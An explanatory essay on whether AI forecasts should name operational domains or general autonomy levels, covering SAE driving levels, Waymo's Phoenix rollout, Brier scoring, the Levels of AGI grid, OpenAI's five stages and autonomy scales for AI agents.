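# Forecasting AI by operational domain or by general autonomy level

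## Levels, domains and what a forecast must specify

A level taxonomy sorts systems into a few numbered tiers of autonomy or capability. The best known is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard for vehicle engineers also known as J3016. It has six levels, from cars that a person drives to cars that could drive themselves anywhere. Researchers have since proposed similar levels for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Forecasters like such tiers because they are short, but a tier leaves out most of the conditions in which a system works, and some forecasters prefer to name those conditions themselves.

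In 2016, somebody might have forecast "Level 4 cars by 2020" or "paid rides with no driver, open to the public, in one named city by 2020". A Level 4 car, roughly, does all the driving and needs no person to take over, but only in the conditions its maker designed it for. Both forecasts seem to be about robotaxis, and neither is yet precise enough to judge true or false.

In Phoenix, Arizona, whether the forecast came true depends on how its terms are defined. According to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car unit, began carrying a few hundred selected customers without safety drivers in the summer of 2019, under agreements that barred them from discussing the rides publicly. On 8 October 2020 Waymo (2020) opened the driverless cars to existing members of its public service and promised to admit other people over the following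 weeks. If "by 2020" means before 1 January 2020, the forecast failed, because the public could not yet take the rides. If it means by the end of that year, the forecast came true, provided that a service with a waiting list counts as "open to the public". The forecast must also specify the city's boundary, since Waymo wrote "Phoenix" where Bloomberg wrote "suburban Phoenix". Finally, it must specify whether "no driver" allows for remote staff who advise a car when it gets stuck, which SAE classes as assistance and not as driving.

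These questions are fussy, but a judge could answer them with a map, a calendar and the company's terms of service. The Level 4 forecast is harder to judge because it doesn't specify how many cars are needed, whether people must be able to buy them or a test vehicle is enough, or where they must run. SAE counts the driverless shuttles that have circled airports for decades as Level 4, so if a shuttle counts as a car, the forecast was already true when it was made. A judge also couldn't test a car to determine its level, because the manufacturer assigns it. Once all the missing details are filled in, the Level 4 forecast reads much like the Phoenix one.

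### The terms

An *operational domain* is the set of conditions and tasks in which a system performs to a stated standard. Suppose the standard for a robot vacuum cleaner is picking up nearly all the crumbs. If it does so on tiles and short carpet but fails on a shaggy rug and stops at the stairs, its operational domain is tiles and short carpet on one storey. For driving, engineers use a related term, the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, places, hours) in which a feature is designed to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to drive only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A car designed for rain may still handle rain badly, so an ODD can include conditions that are outside the car's operational domain.

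The *deployed domain* is the part of the operational domain in which a system is in service. It also depends on law, cost and business choice, so it does not show everywhere the system can work. For example, a family may run the vacuum cleaner only in the kitchen because the noise in the hall wakes the baby, even though the machine can clean the hall.

*Coverage* is the share of all relevant trips or tasks that falls inside a domain, so it depends on what counts as relevant. If the vacuum cleaner works only in the kitchen, and the kitchen is a third of the floor, it covers a third of the vacuuming but only a few percent of all the housework. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, have tried to include coverage in a question. Metaculus' *When will 5%, 10%, and 20% of the US population have access…* (2024) asks for the dates at which those shares of Americans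 will have access to Level 4 or Level 5 driving. Adding a denominator improves the level forecast, but this one counts people rather than trips. Somebody who lives inside a service area may make most of their trips outside it.

*Capability* is what a system can do when tested, and *autonomy* is how much it is allowed or designed to do without a person's involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the two for AI agents, which are programs that take actions on a user's behalf. An agent that does well on benchmarks has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a much weaker agent can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. The paper therefore treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A forecast of what AI will be able to do may have a quite different date from a forecast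 of what people will let it do unsupervised.

### The driving levels in brief

SAE sorts features by how they divide the driving between person and machine. An important part of that division is the *fallback*, the person or system that brings the vehicle to safety when the automated system can no longer drive.

- Level 0, No Driving Automation: a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
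- Level 1, Driver Assistance: the feature handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2, Partial Driving Automation: the feature handles both steering and speed while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3, Conditional Driving Automation: the system does all the driving within its ODD, and a person must take over when it prompts them.
- Level 4, High Driving Automation: the system does all the driving within its ODD and provides its own fallback.
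- Level 5, Full Driving Automation: the system does all of this wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could drive.

From Level 1 to Level 4, the ODD can be any size, so SAE holds that an accurate description of a feature gives both its level and its ODD. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, treats the level and ODD together as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do.

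Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, modelled their scale for general AI on the driving levels and hoped it would be useful in the same way. The scale grades how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. They grade autonomy on a separate scale.

### Deciding and scoring a forecast

*Resolution criteria* are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. Without them, two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about who was right. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, events that are months apart. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear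 what "regularly sells" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, name a source that will resolve the question, fix the dates and consider edge cases in advance. They also recommend a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test. Metaculus advises splitting such a question into several that pass, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

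A forecast that names a level can also have careful criteria. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* sets out a $10,000 charity bet in which the programmer John Carmack predicts that cars meeting SAE Level 5 will be commercially available for passenger use in major cities by 1 January 2030, and Jeff Atwood bets against him. They define "major cities" as any of the ten most populous in the United States, and "completely autonomous" as performing all driving tasks in all conditions short of natural disasters and emergencies. These criteria are better than most, but suppose that in 2030 a company sells rides everywhere in Phoenix, in any weather, in cars that cannot leave the metropolitan area. A passenger might well call that complete autonomy in a major city. Carmack would still lose, because J3016 classifies those cars as Level 4. A Level 5 system has no geographical limit within its region of the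 world.

Once a judge can settle a question, anybody can score the probabilities that people gave. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score,

(p − outcome)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and wrong one scores 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. On the last day of 2015 a Metaculus user, zavaindar (2015), opened the question *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* The community gave it 35% and it resolved No, for a score of (0.35 − 0)² = 0.1225.

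The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states a probability p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. The formula also shows why a few forecasts are weak evidence of skill. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who answers 70% beats one who answers 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, while luck on a single question typically shifts the gap by about nine times that. It would take more than 300 independent questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error. Forecasts about driverless cars are not independent, since one company's delay can make a dozen of them wrong at once.

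Scores on different questions are also hard to compare. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take…* (2022) specifies its domain as a self-driving taxi ride from Oakland to San Francisco during rush hour. The community gave it a 1% chance and it resolved No, for a Brier score of 0.0001. That score shouldn't be credited to the wording, because the Oakland question stayed open until the day before its target date, whereas forecasting on the 2018 question closed in March 2016, nearly two years ahead. A fair comparison of level forecasts with domain forecasts would have to match them for lead time and difficulty, and few people have written questions with such a comparison in mind.

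### Three views

SAE defends levels on practical grounds: they clarify what the human driver has to do, help lawmakers set the scope of a rule, and give everyone a time-saving shorthand. Morris and colleagues likewise want a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. People who take this view can admit that a bare number is incomplete, as SAE does when it asks for the ODD alongside the level. On this view, a forecaster who takes "Level 4" to mean "can drive anywhere" has misread the scale. The evidence for this is the text of the scales, which defines the correct reading. The text of the AGI levels leaves more to be filled in. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI as tools for judging claims, praises the levels for making generality explicit but notes that the human percentiles behind them need further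 specification.

Others argue that forecasters should name the domain from the start, because systems become useful in one place or one task at a time, for reasons that differ from case to case, and because a judge can settle a question about a named service or task. Researchers at Google have moved partly in this direction in how they measure progress. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes the AGI levels as a first step and proposes a taxonomy of the separate cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. The most important evidence here is the record of resolved forecasts and the way driverless services and AI agents have spread. If coverage can grow a great deal while the level stays the same, a forecast of the level misses most of the change.

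The domain view relies on a long list of narrow questions, which may miss a change that arrives everywhere at once. That worry leads to the third view, that AI skills rise together closely enough for one general measure to be enough. At school, pupils who do well in mathematics tend to do well in French, so a pupil's average mark is a decent guide to an exam they have not yet sat. The equivalent for AI is a *general capability factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. Morris and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that a system which passes most of a broad benchmark at some level can be treated, for practical purposes, as having that level of generality, since any remaining failures would be too unusual to matter. Critics point to *jaggedness*, the unevenness of an AI system's abilities across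 tasks, relative to people's.

Benchmark statistics can settle part of that dispute. They can show how much of the variation in scores one dimension accounts for and, more importantly, whether that dimension predicts scores on tasks left out when it was estimated. But benchmarks measure capability, so a general factor could predict every test score fairly well and still be a poor guide to the year in which a city licenses a driverless taxi.

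## What the driving levels record and what they leave out

The driving levels mostly record whether the person behind the wheel of a partly automated car needs to keep watching the road. SAE International divides driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the surroundings and responding to them. Engineers call these jobs together the dynamic driving task, which doesn't include choosing a destination. A feature counts as automation only if it keeps responding to the road, so ordinary cruise control, which holds its speed whatever the car in front does, is Level 0.

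The four steps from Level 0 to Level 4 concern how the person and the system divide this work. Only the step from Level 4 to Level 5 concerns conditions, and it depends solely on whether the manufacturer designed the feature only for certain conditions. SAE's summary table lists the ODD only as "Limited" at every level from 1 to 4. The same word would describe both a shuttle on one kilometre of private road and a car that can drive every road in Europe except the icy ones.

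SAE assigns levels to features, and one car can have features at several levels. One of SAE's examples is a car with Level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The driver uses them one after another. So a forecast of "Level 4 features in family cars by 2025" could come true if a manufacturer sold a car that parks itself in a few garages.

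Because manufacturers assign the levels, a level describes what they intend a feature to do. A feature designed for Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 when the car reaches a road it can't drive. Someone who dozes off while a Level 3 feature is driving is still officially the fallback. A prototype intended for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even with an employee at the wheel. A company can therefore truthfully report "Level 4" cars years before it lets any of them drive without one, and a forecaster who counts such reports is measuring what companies intend their cars to do.

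### Two axes on one scale

SAE acknowledges that how the driver and the system divide the work is separate from the conditions in which the system operates. Distance-keeping cruise control might work only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at all speeds, and the driver's job is the same in each case. A full description would need two axes, but SAE writes that, for simplicity, the taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels".

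A system with a higher SAE level is not necessarily harder to build, as SAE's own example shows. Airport shuttles have been Level 4 for decades, but they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep out other traffic, pedestrians and the weather. It is much harder to build a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, among other vehicles and in bad weather, even though it calls on a person when it can't handle the conditions.

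For this reason SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name categories and don't rank them. A higher level does not imply a better feature, a more sophisticated one or one that will arrive later. But the levels are ranks in one respect, since the system takes over more of the work at each step from 0 to 4. In its notes on the scale's German predecessor, SAE also lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among the things it added, which gives readers some encouragement to mistake the numbers for a ladder.

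Invented figures can illustrate how much a single level leaves out. Suppose people in a region make 10 million trips a day. One company's shuttles can handle 1,000 of them, all between airport terminals. Another company's robotaxis can handle 3 million, in and around the cities. The shuttle company then adapts its system to ordinary roads and increases its coverage a thousandfold, to 1 million trips.

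| System | Trips a day it can handle | Coverage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport shuttles | 1,000 | 0.01% | 4 |
| The same company after a thousandfold gain | 1,000,000 | 10% | 4 |
| City robotaxis | 3,000,000 | 30% | 4 |

The robotaxis start with 3,000 times the coverage of the shuttles, though both are at Level 4. A prediction of "Level 4" for the shuttle company was already correct before the company left the airport, so a forecaster who foresaw the move would score no better than one who expected it never to happen.

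The level can also change while coverage stays the same. Suppose a carmaker sells a Level 3 feature for highway traffic jams, then improves it so that the car can always bring itself to a safe stop. The feature is now Level 4. It still works in the same jams on the same highways, but the commuter may now go to sleep. A forecast of coverage would not show this change, even though it matters a lot to the commuter.

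Coverage itself depends on several limits at once, because a feature works as designed only when every condition in its ODD holds. Suppose half of all trips stay on roads that a car can handle, 80% take place at hours when it can run, and 90% take place in suitable weather. If these conditions are independent of one another, the car's coverage is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36,

or 36% of trips. Removing the weather limit would raise coverage to 40%, while removing the limit on roads would double it to 72%. Engineers might find the weather harder, so a technical breakthrough can add less coverage than a routine extension of the map. Neither would alter the level.

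It also matters whether a forecaster counts trips or miles. Level 4 highway features in private cars might drive a third of all the miles in a region without completing a trip, because somebody has to drive each car to the highway and from the exit to its destination.

Only Level 5 removes the limits, and even there SAE makes exceptions. A Level 5 car need not cope with white-out snowstorms, flooded roads or sheet ice, which a typically skilled driver couldn't handle either. A car that could drive on every road in the United States, but stays out of Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons, can still be Level 5. SAE reasons that the border doesn't limit the technology. In a footnote about ODDs, however, SAE accepts that manufacturers may also restrict them for business reasons, such as potential revenue. If a company's cars could drive anywhere in the country, but it offered rides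 in only ten cities because the others would be unprofitable, the footnote suggests Level 4 but the border exception suggests Level 5. An outsider who sees only the ten cities can't tell whether the reason is money or technology. The outcome of a bet on Level 5, such as Carmack and Atwood's, could depend on how such a case is classified.

### Where the numbers came from

In 1978, long before anyone sold a driverless ride, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a numbered scale of automation for undersea machines controlled jointly by people and computers. It ran from a person making every decision to a computer deciding and acting alone. According to *Unsafe At Any Level*, in Communications of the ACM, Sheridan said much later that such levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and gave the driving levels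 as an example of a scale that did not suit its context.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, complained that people misread these scales by assuming that a vehicle operates at only one level and that each level is harder to reach than the one below. In 2013 Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a scale for cars in a study of the legal consequences of automation, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published another, with levels from 0 to 4. Neither scale distinguished a driverless car that works in one district from one that works everywhere.

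SAE largely adopted the German levels in January 2014 and added Level 5. Brad Templeton, who worked with Google's early self-driving team, writes in Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's “levels” of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018) that SAE wanted to make clear that a Level 4 car did not go everywhere. Level 5 was in effect a reminder that Level 4 is limited to particular domains, but placing it at the top of the scale also made Level 4 look like an unfinished version of Level 5.

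### What critics object to

In 2020 two social researchers, Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, argued that the scale encourages a false story about progress, in which automation increases along a line, each step replaces a little more human work, and more automation is always better. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (2026), Kim, Novakazi and colleagues review this and many other criticisms, and add that the levels leave out roads, infrastructure and the way people use a vehicle, all of which affect whether a driverless service can run in a given place.

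The order in which products arrived supports Stayton and Stilgoe. By Templeton's account in Robohub, the first commercial vehicle was a slow shuttle with no controls inside, which is Level 4. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, came later and used entirely different technology. Audi announced a Level 3 traffic-jam feature later still. If airport shuttles count, as SAE says they do, Level 4 preceded both by decades. Anyone who had used the level numbers to predict the order of arrival would have been wrong. Templeton would sort driverless cars by where they work instead, with rough categories such as highways, fast city streets and slow city streets, and finer ones for snow, crowds or animals.

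Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, worries more about Level 2. As long as a driver supervises, Level 2 includes both features that only keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance and features that take it through junctions, past traffic lights and across oncoming traffic. Carmakers call the more capable kind "Level 2+", a label that SAE does not permit. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposes making the label official for any Level 2 feature that can turn at a junction or take a highway ramp, and regulating such features like Level 3.

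The proposal is based on how drivers behave. People supervise a system less closely as it improves, and a driver who has watched a car make a hundred good left turns may not be ready for a bad one. Widening the domain can therefore make a car more dangerous without changing its level. SAE also requires Level 3 and Level 4 features to switch themselves off outside their ODD, but not Level 2 features, so a highway assistant may still run on a street full of pedestrians.

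In Streetsblog USA's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), Koopman also describes how a company testing a driverless car can try to escape the rules for higher levels by telling regulators that the car is only Level 2 because an employee is watching. The claim is false under SAE's rule about design intent. But no test can establish a car's level, so a regulator challenging the company would have to show what its engineers intended.

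*Unsafe At Any Level*, by researchers who study how people work with automation in aircraft and military operations, argues that the levels also lead to bad designs. It compares a Level 2 driver to someone on a team of two in which only the other person has the instructions. The driver may have to finish the job at any moment, without notice, and will be entirely at fault if the team fails. This requires constant monitoring, which engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up for long. The paper's main example is Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018 when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier. Tesla replied that the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention.

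This is a strong argument that the driver's role at Level 2 suits people poorly. It is a weaker argument against the taxonomy, because carmakers had their own reasons to sell these features and SAE says a level implies no judgement about safety. But it does give forecasters a reason to be careful with counts of Level 2 cars. A level records the role the driver should play, so these counts don't show how many drivers are watching the road.

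### How people understand the levels

If the levels are mainly about the driver's role, people should be able to tell from them what that role is. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested this in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*. In July 2018, they recruited 292 people, largely through university websites, with an average age a little over 60. Of these, 111 read SAE's names and definitions, and 181 read plainer ones that the researchers had written. For each of six types of automation, participants ticked which of four jobs they would still have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, and responding in an emergency. They earned a point for each job they got right.

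The average score was 2.77 out of 4, while tossing a coin for each job would score 2. People did best at the two ends of the scale, where either the driver or the machine does nearly everything. The plainer wording raised scores for two types, lowered them for two and made no significant difference for the others.

The lowest scores, between 1.35 and 1.62, were for the researchers' own versions of Level 4, which they described as doing all the driving in limited conditions, such as only on highways. These scores are lower than a coin flip would get, which may be partly due to the question. What a driver has to do in such a car depends on where it is, and someone who imagines a whole trip would expect to steer and brake before and after the highway.

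*Levels of What?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) tested drivers' understanding on the road. The researchers put each of 20 people in the driver's seat of a Volvo around San Francisco. The car appeared to drive itself, but a test driver was controlling it with hidden pedals and a second steering wheel in the back. Its Level 2 mode was available everywhere and needed constant supervision. Its Level 4 mode worked only in congested traffic, but let the driver read or answer email. The researchers explained both modes before each drive, in an interview room and again in the car.

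After about 90 minutes of driving, the participants knew that they had to pay attention in the Level 2 mode and could relax in the Level 4 mode, although some were unsure who was in control at Level 2. They were less clear about the conditions each mode was meant for. Some thought the Level 4 mode was better for cruising at highway speeds, and some thought the Level 2 mode needed other cars around it. Participants also wrongly believed the Level 4 mode could detect traffic lights and signs. The sample was only twenty people, who were describing two modes of one car and did not have to interpret SAE's numbers. Still, they had heard about both the role and the domain, and they mostly misunderstood the domain.

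Larger surveys are harder to interpret. In 2021 the market research firm J.D. Power asked drivers to choose the right definition of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle". Streetsblog California's *Most Drivers Can't Differentiate AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021) reported that 37% understood what such a car was. Koopman replied in Streetsblog USA that the question made no sense. The survey counted descriptions of both Level 4 and Level 5 as correct, but SAE advises against the term "self-driving" and considers it a mistake to call a Level 4 car "fully automated". The 37% figure is therefore a doubtful measure of what drivers know. The survey's designers included specialists from an MIT research consortium and a group that educates the public about automated vehicles, so their mistake is good evidence that experts misuse the levels too.

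J.D. Power surveyed 4,000 American vehicle owners the following year. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (2022), the owners used the same three terms, "assisted driving", "driver assistance" and "semi-autonomous", for both Level 2 and Level 3. Confusing the two levels is dangerous because only Level 2 requires the driver to watch the road.

Some confusion about automated driving has little to do with the SAE levels. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no car on sale in Europe had even a Level 3 feature. They also cite research finding that drivers felt less responsible for safety when a system's brand name included "auto" or "automatic" than when it included "assist". Carmakers choose those names and would be free to do so under any taxonomy.

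People seem to treat higher levels as better, at least in part. In a nationwide American survey, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that people generally expected higher levels to be more effective at preventing crashes from causes such as distracted driving, though they distrusted Level 5 the most. These answers may be reasonable opinions about the machines, but they rank the levels by merit, and SAE's definitions give no grounds for that.

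### Flaws and misuse

Much of this evidence shows careless reading more than a fault in SAE's levels. SAE asks for the ODD alongside the level and calls the pair a "usage specification". The driver's role also deserves its own scale, because it determines whether somebody may sleep at the wheel and matters to a court deciding who was responsible for a crash. *Driving Automation Definitions* shows how directly the levels can express this role. At Level 3, you may have to drive to stay safe. In a Level 4 car with a steering wheel, you may have to drive to reach your destination, but not for safety.

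Even some critics of the driving levels want to keep them for defining responsibility. In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) think a level is not enough to compare systems, since one Level 4 car may be able to drive at night and another may not. But they keep SAE's numbers as a "level of responsibility", which they consider essential for the law. They add a short code for the domain and a rating of technical readiness to each number, because a research prototype and a licensed taxi can also share a level.

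Kim and colleagues admit that designing a clearly better taxonomy is hard. At their workshop, seven experts discussed how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. The experts described manufacturers and officials who begin with levels, then switch to specific features when they have to design a car or write a rule. The researchers also checked the owner's manuals of several Level 2 systems, including Tesla's and Ford's, and found that manufacturers do not use the taxonomy there. Seven people are thin evidence for an industry's habits, but switching to features is sensible because a level is enough to start a discussion but too general for an engineer or a lawyer to work from.

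Some of the errors are plainly misuse. SAE rules out giving a level without its operating conditions, treating the levels as a timetable, calling a taxi limited to one city "fully automated" and passing off a Level 4 prototype as Level 2. Other problems would remain even if everybody followed the standard. The level would still record only whether the operating conditions are limited, and would still depend on what the manufacturer claims. The problem with the numbering comes partly from misuse and partly from the standard itself. SAE says the levels are not a ranking, but it numbered them in ascending order when it could have used only their names.

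"Level 4" is still useful to a forecaster who follows SAE's advice and names the operational design domain (ODD), because it specifies that no passenger will ever have to take over. But the level and the ODD describe a design, so the forecaster must also specify how well the cars have to drive and how many trips they have to make.

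## Levels proposed for general AI

SAE combined two axes into a single set of levels. Morris and colleagues adapted the idea to general AI but used a grid. Its rows rank systems by how well they perform compared with people. Its columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

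| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2 (images), Grammarly (spelling and grammar) | None yet |
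| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

The examples describe 2023 systems, and a 2025 revision that renamed Level 4 (previously "Virtuoso") did not update them. Level 0 covers things without AI, such as calculators. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a judge would compare a system's English prose only with that of fluent, literate adults.

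A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues thought the chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots Level 1 overall. They would like developers to publish a model's level on each kind of task in its documentation, which would be more useful to a forecaster than the overall level.

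The grid gives breadth its own axis, and its rating rule allows for uneven ability. The grid also helps with arguments about whether AGI has arrived. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots were already AGI because they could do so many different things. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Morris and colleagues place the first definition at Level 1 and the second nearer Level 4, and think Level 2 fits many other definitions. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" could mean any of these, and a level number at least shows which one the forecaster meant.

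The breadth axis has only two positions, however. Morris and colleagues would probably class a car that can drive itself anywhere as a Level 4 or 5 Narrow AI, in the same breadth category as a chess program. A company could expand its self-driving service from one suburb to a whole continent, and its cars would still be classed as narrow.

### The grid as a forecasting target

Judging the forecast "a Competent AGI will exist by the end of 2028" requires a list of tasks, the share of them that a system must pass, and a sample of skilled adults for each task. Morris and colleagues leave the list and the share open because they want people from many organisations and disciplines to help decide. They write in one place that a system must reach the level on "most" tasks, and in another that the required share will be very high, though probably below 100%.

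The pass mark could move the date of Competent AGI by years. On a hypothetical benchmark of 200 tasks, suppose the best system matches the median skilled adult on 110 tasks in the first year, 150 in the second, 170 in the third and 185 in the fourth. Competent AGI would arrive in the first year if the pass mark were half the tasks, but not until the fourth if it were 90%.

A low pass mark can also rank systems oddly. A system that beats every human at 98 of the 200 tasks, and is no better than an unskilled person at the rest, would be rated Emerging. Many employers would prefer it to a system that matches the median skilled person at 102 tasks and is equally poor at the rest, but the second system would be rated higher, as Competent.

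The number of tasks a system passes depends on how finely the testers divide the work. A system that learns to write well gains three passes if letters, essays and reports are separate tasks, but only one if they are grouped as "writing". Morris and colleagues also want testers to keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. Forecasters may therefore have to make a forecast before the list of tasks used to judge it exists.

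The human baseline can also change. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the sample may use tools, including AI tools. They suggest that a fair test of a self-driving car would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. By the same reasoning, a fair test of an AI programmer would compare it with programmers who have AI assistants, so the standard would rise as the assistants improved.

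Morris and colleagues are clearer about deployment. It is enough to demonstrate that a system can do the tasks, because requiring companies to deploy it would bring in legal, social and ethical obstacles. The levels therefore measure capability, and a judge doesn't have to decide whether a delay was due to the technology or the law. But a correct forecast of the level could still be a poor forecast of what people will be able to use. Morris and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, which they rate Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, even though it sometimes gives hands the wrong number of fingers. In practice it may be only Competent, because most users struggle to write the prompts that get the best out of it (some people made money by selling good ones).

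A separate table ranks autonomy from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels but does not determine which level people choose. For example, a driving school would still need some cars that can't drive themselves, even if other cars could drive themselves everywhere.

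Morris and colleagues also suggest which systems would make each autonomy level possible, or likely to succeed with users. An AI consultant, which might summarise documents on request, is likely to succeed with either an Expert Narrow AI or an Emerging AGI. For full autonomy, they list only Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. Waymo's cars suggest that a narrow system can reach full autonomy much sooner. They were carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel in 2020, three years before Morris and colleagues placed the best chatbots at Level 1. The cars could ask remote staff for advice, but Morris and colleagues expect even a fully autonomous AI to know when to consult people. Their table seems to underrate how much autonomy a system can have if its domain is small enough.

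### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a single ladder of five stages. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, the stages were:

- Level 1: AI that can hold a conversation.
- Level 2, "Reasoners": AI that solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
- Level 3, "Agents": AI that can spend several days taking actions for a user.
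- Level 4: AI that can come up with innovations.
- Level 5, "Organizations": AI that can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI placed itself at Level 1, close to Level 2, and called the scale a work in progress.

Almost every stage is defined by a different kind of criterion. Conversation is a way of using a system, problem-solving is an ability, several days is a length of time, and an organisation is a scale of work. None of the stages specifies a domain. A Reasoner, for example, should match someone with a doctorate, but the subject is not specified.

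The reported wording also varies. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives shorter definitions, from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced. It defines an agent as a system that "can take actions", which could describe a chatbot that looks up the weather. It defines Level 4 as AI that "can aid in invention", which could describe AlphaFold, a program that predicted protein shapes before ChatGPT existed and can't hold a conversation. On that reading, the fourth level arrived before the first, so these numbers don't indicate the order of arrival any better than SAE's do. Axios remarked that "reasoning" and "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI.

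A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, objects that the higher levels describe superintelligence, although OpenAI presented the scale as a measure of human-level AI. The objection is strongest at Level 5, since no single person can do the work of a large organisation.

OpenAI has not become much more precise about AGI, the goal at the end of its ladder. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that when the company released the model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Someone who had bet that OpenAI would reach AGI by the end of 2026 could cite Brockman's opinion to the judge, and the other side could reply that he had declined to make it official.

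### Levels of autonomy for agents

Other researchers rank AI agents only by how independently they work, but they judge that independence differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares three such scales. One focuses on the tasks the agent performs, Morris and colleagues' on the agent's role, and Feng and colleagues' on the user's role.

Feng and colleagues' five roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the roles with an agent that has the same model and tools at every level and is always asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. At Level 1 the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises articles. At Level 4 the agent does the research and writes the report, and interrupts the user only when it needs something like a password or a signature. At Level 5 the user can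 only watch the agent or switch it off.

These levels don't include a domain, but the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would take one into account. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A developer who moved the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard would have to renew the certificate. This is close to SAE's advice to give the level and the ODD together, except that the independent body would check the claim.

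To check an agent's level, Feng and colleagues suggest running it on a set of tasks without help, then adding help until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. This partly undoes their separation of autonomy from capability, because the same agent would need more help on harder tasks and get a lower level, with no change to its design. A forecast about certified agents would therefore also have to specify the tasks and the pass mark.

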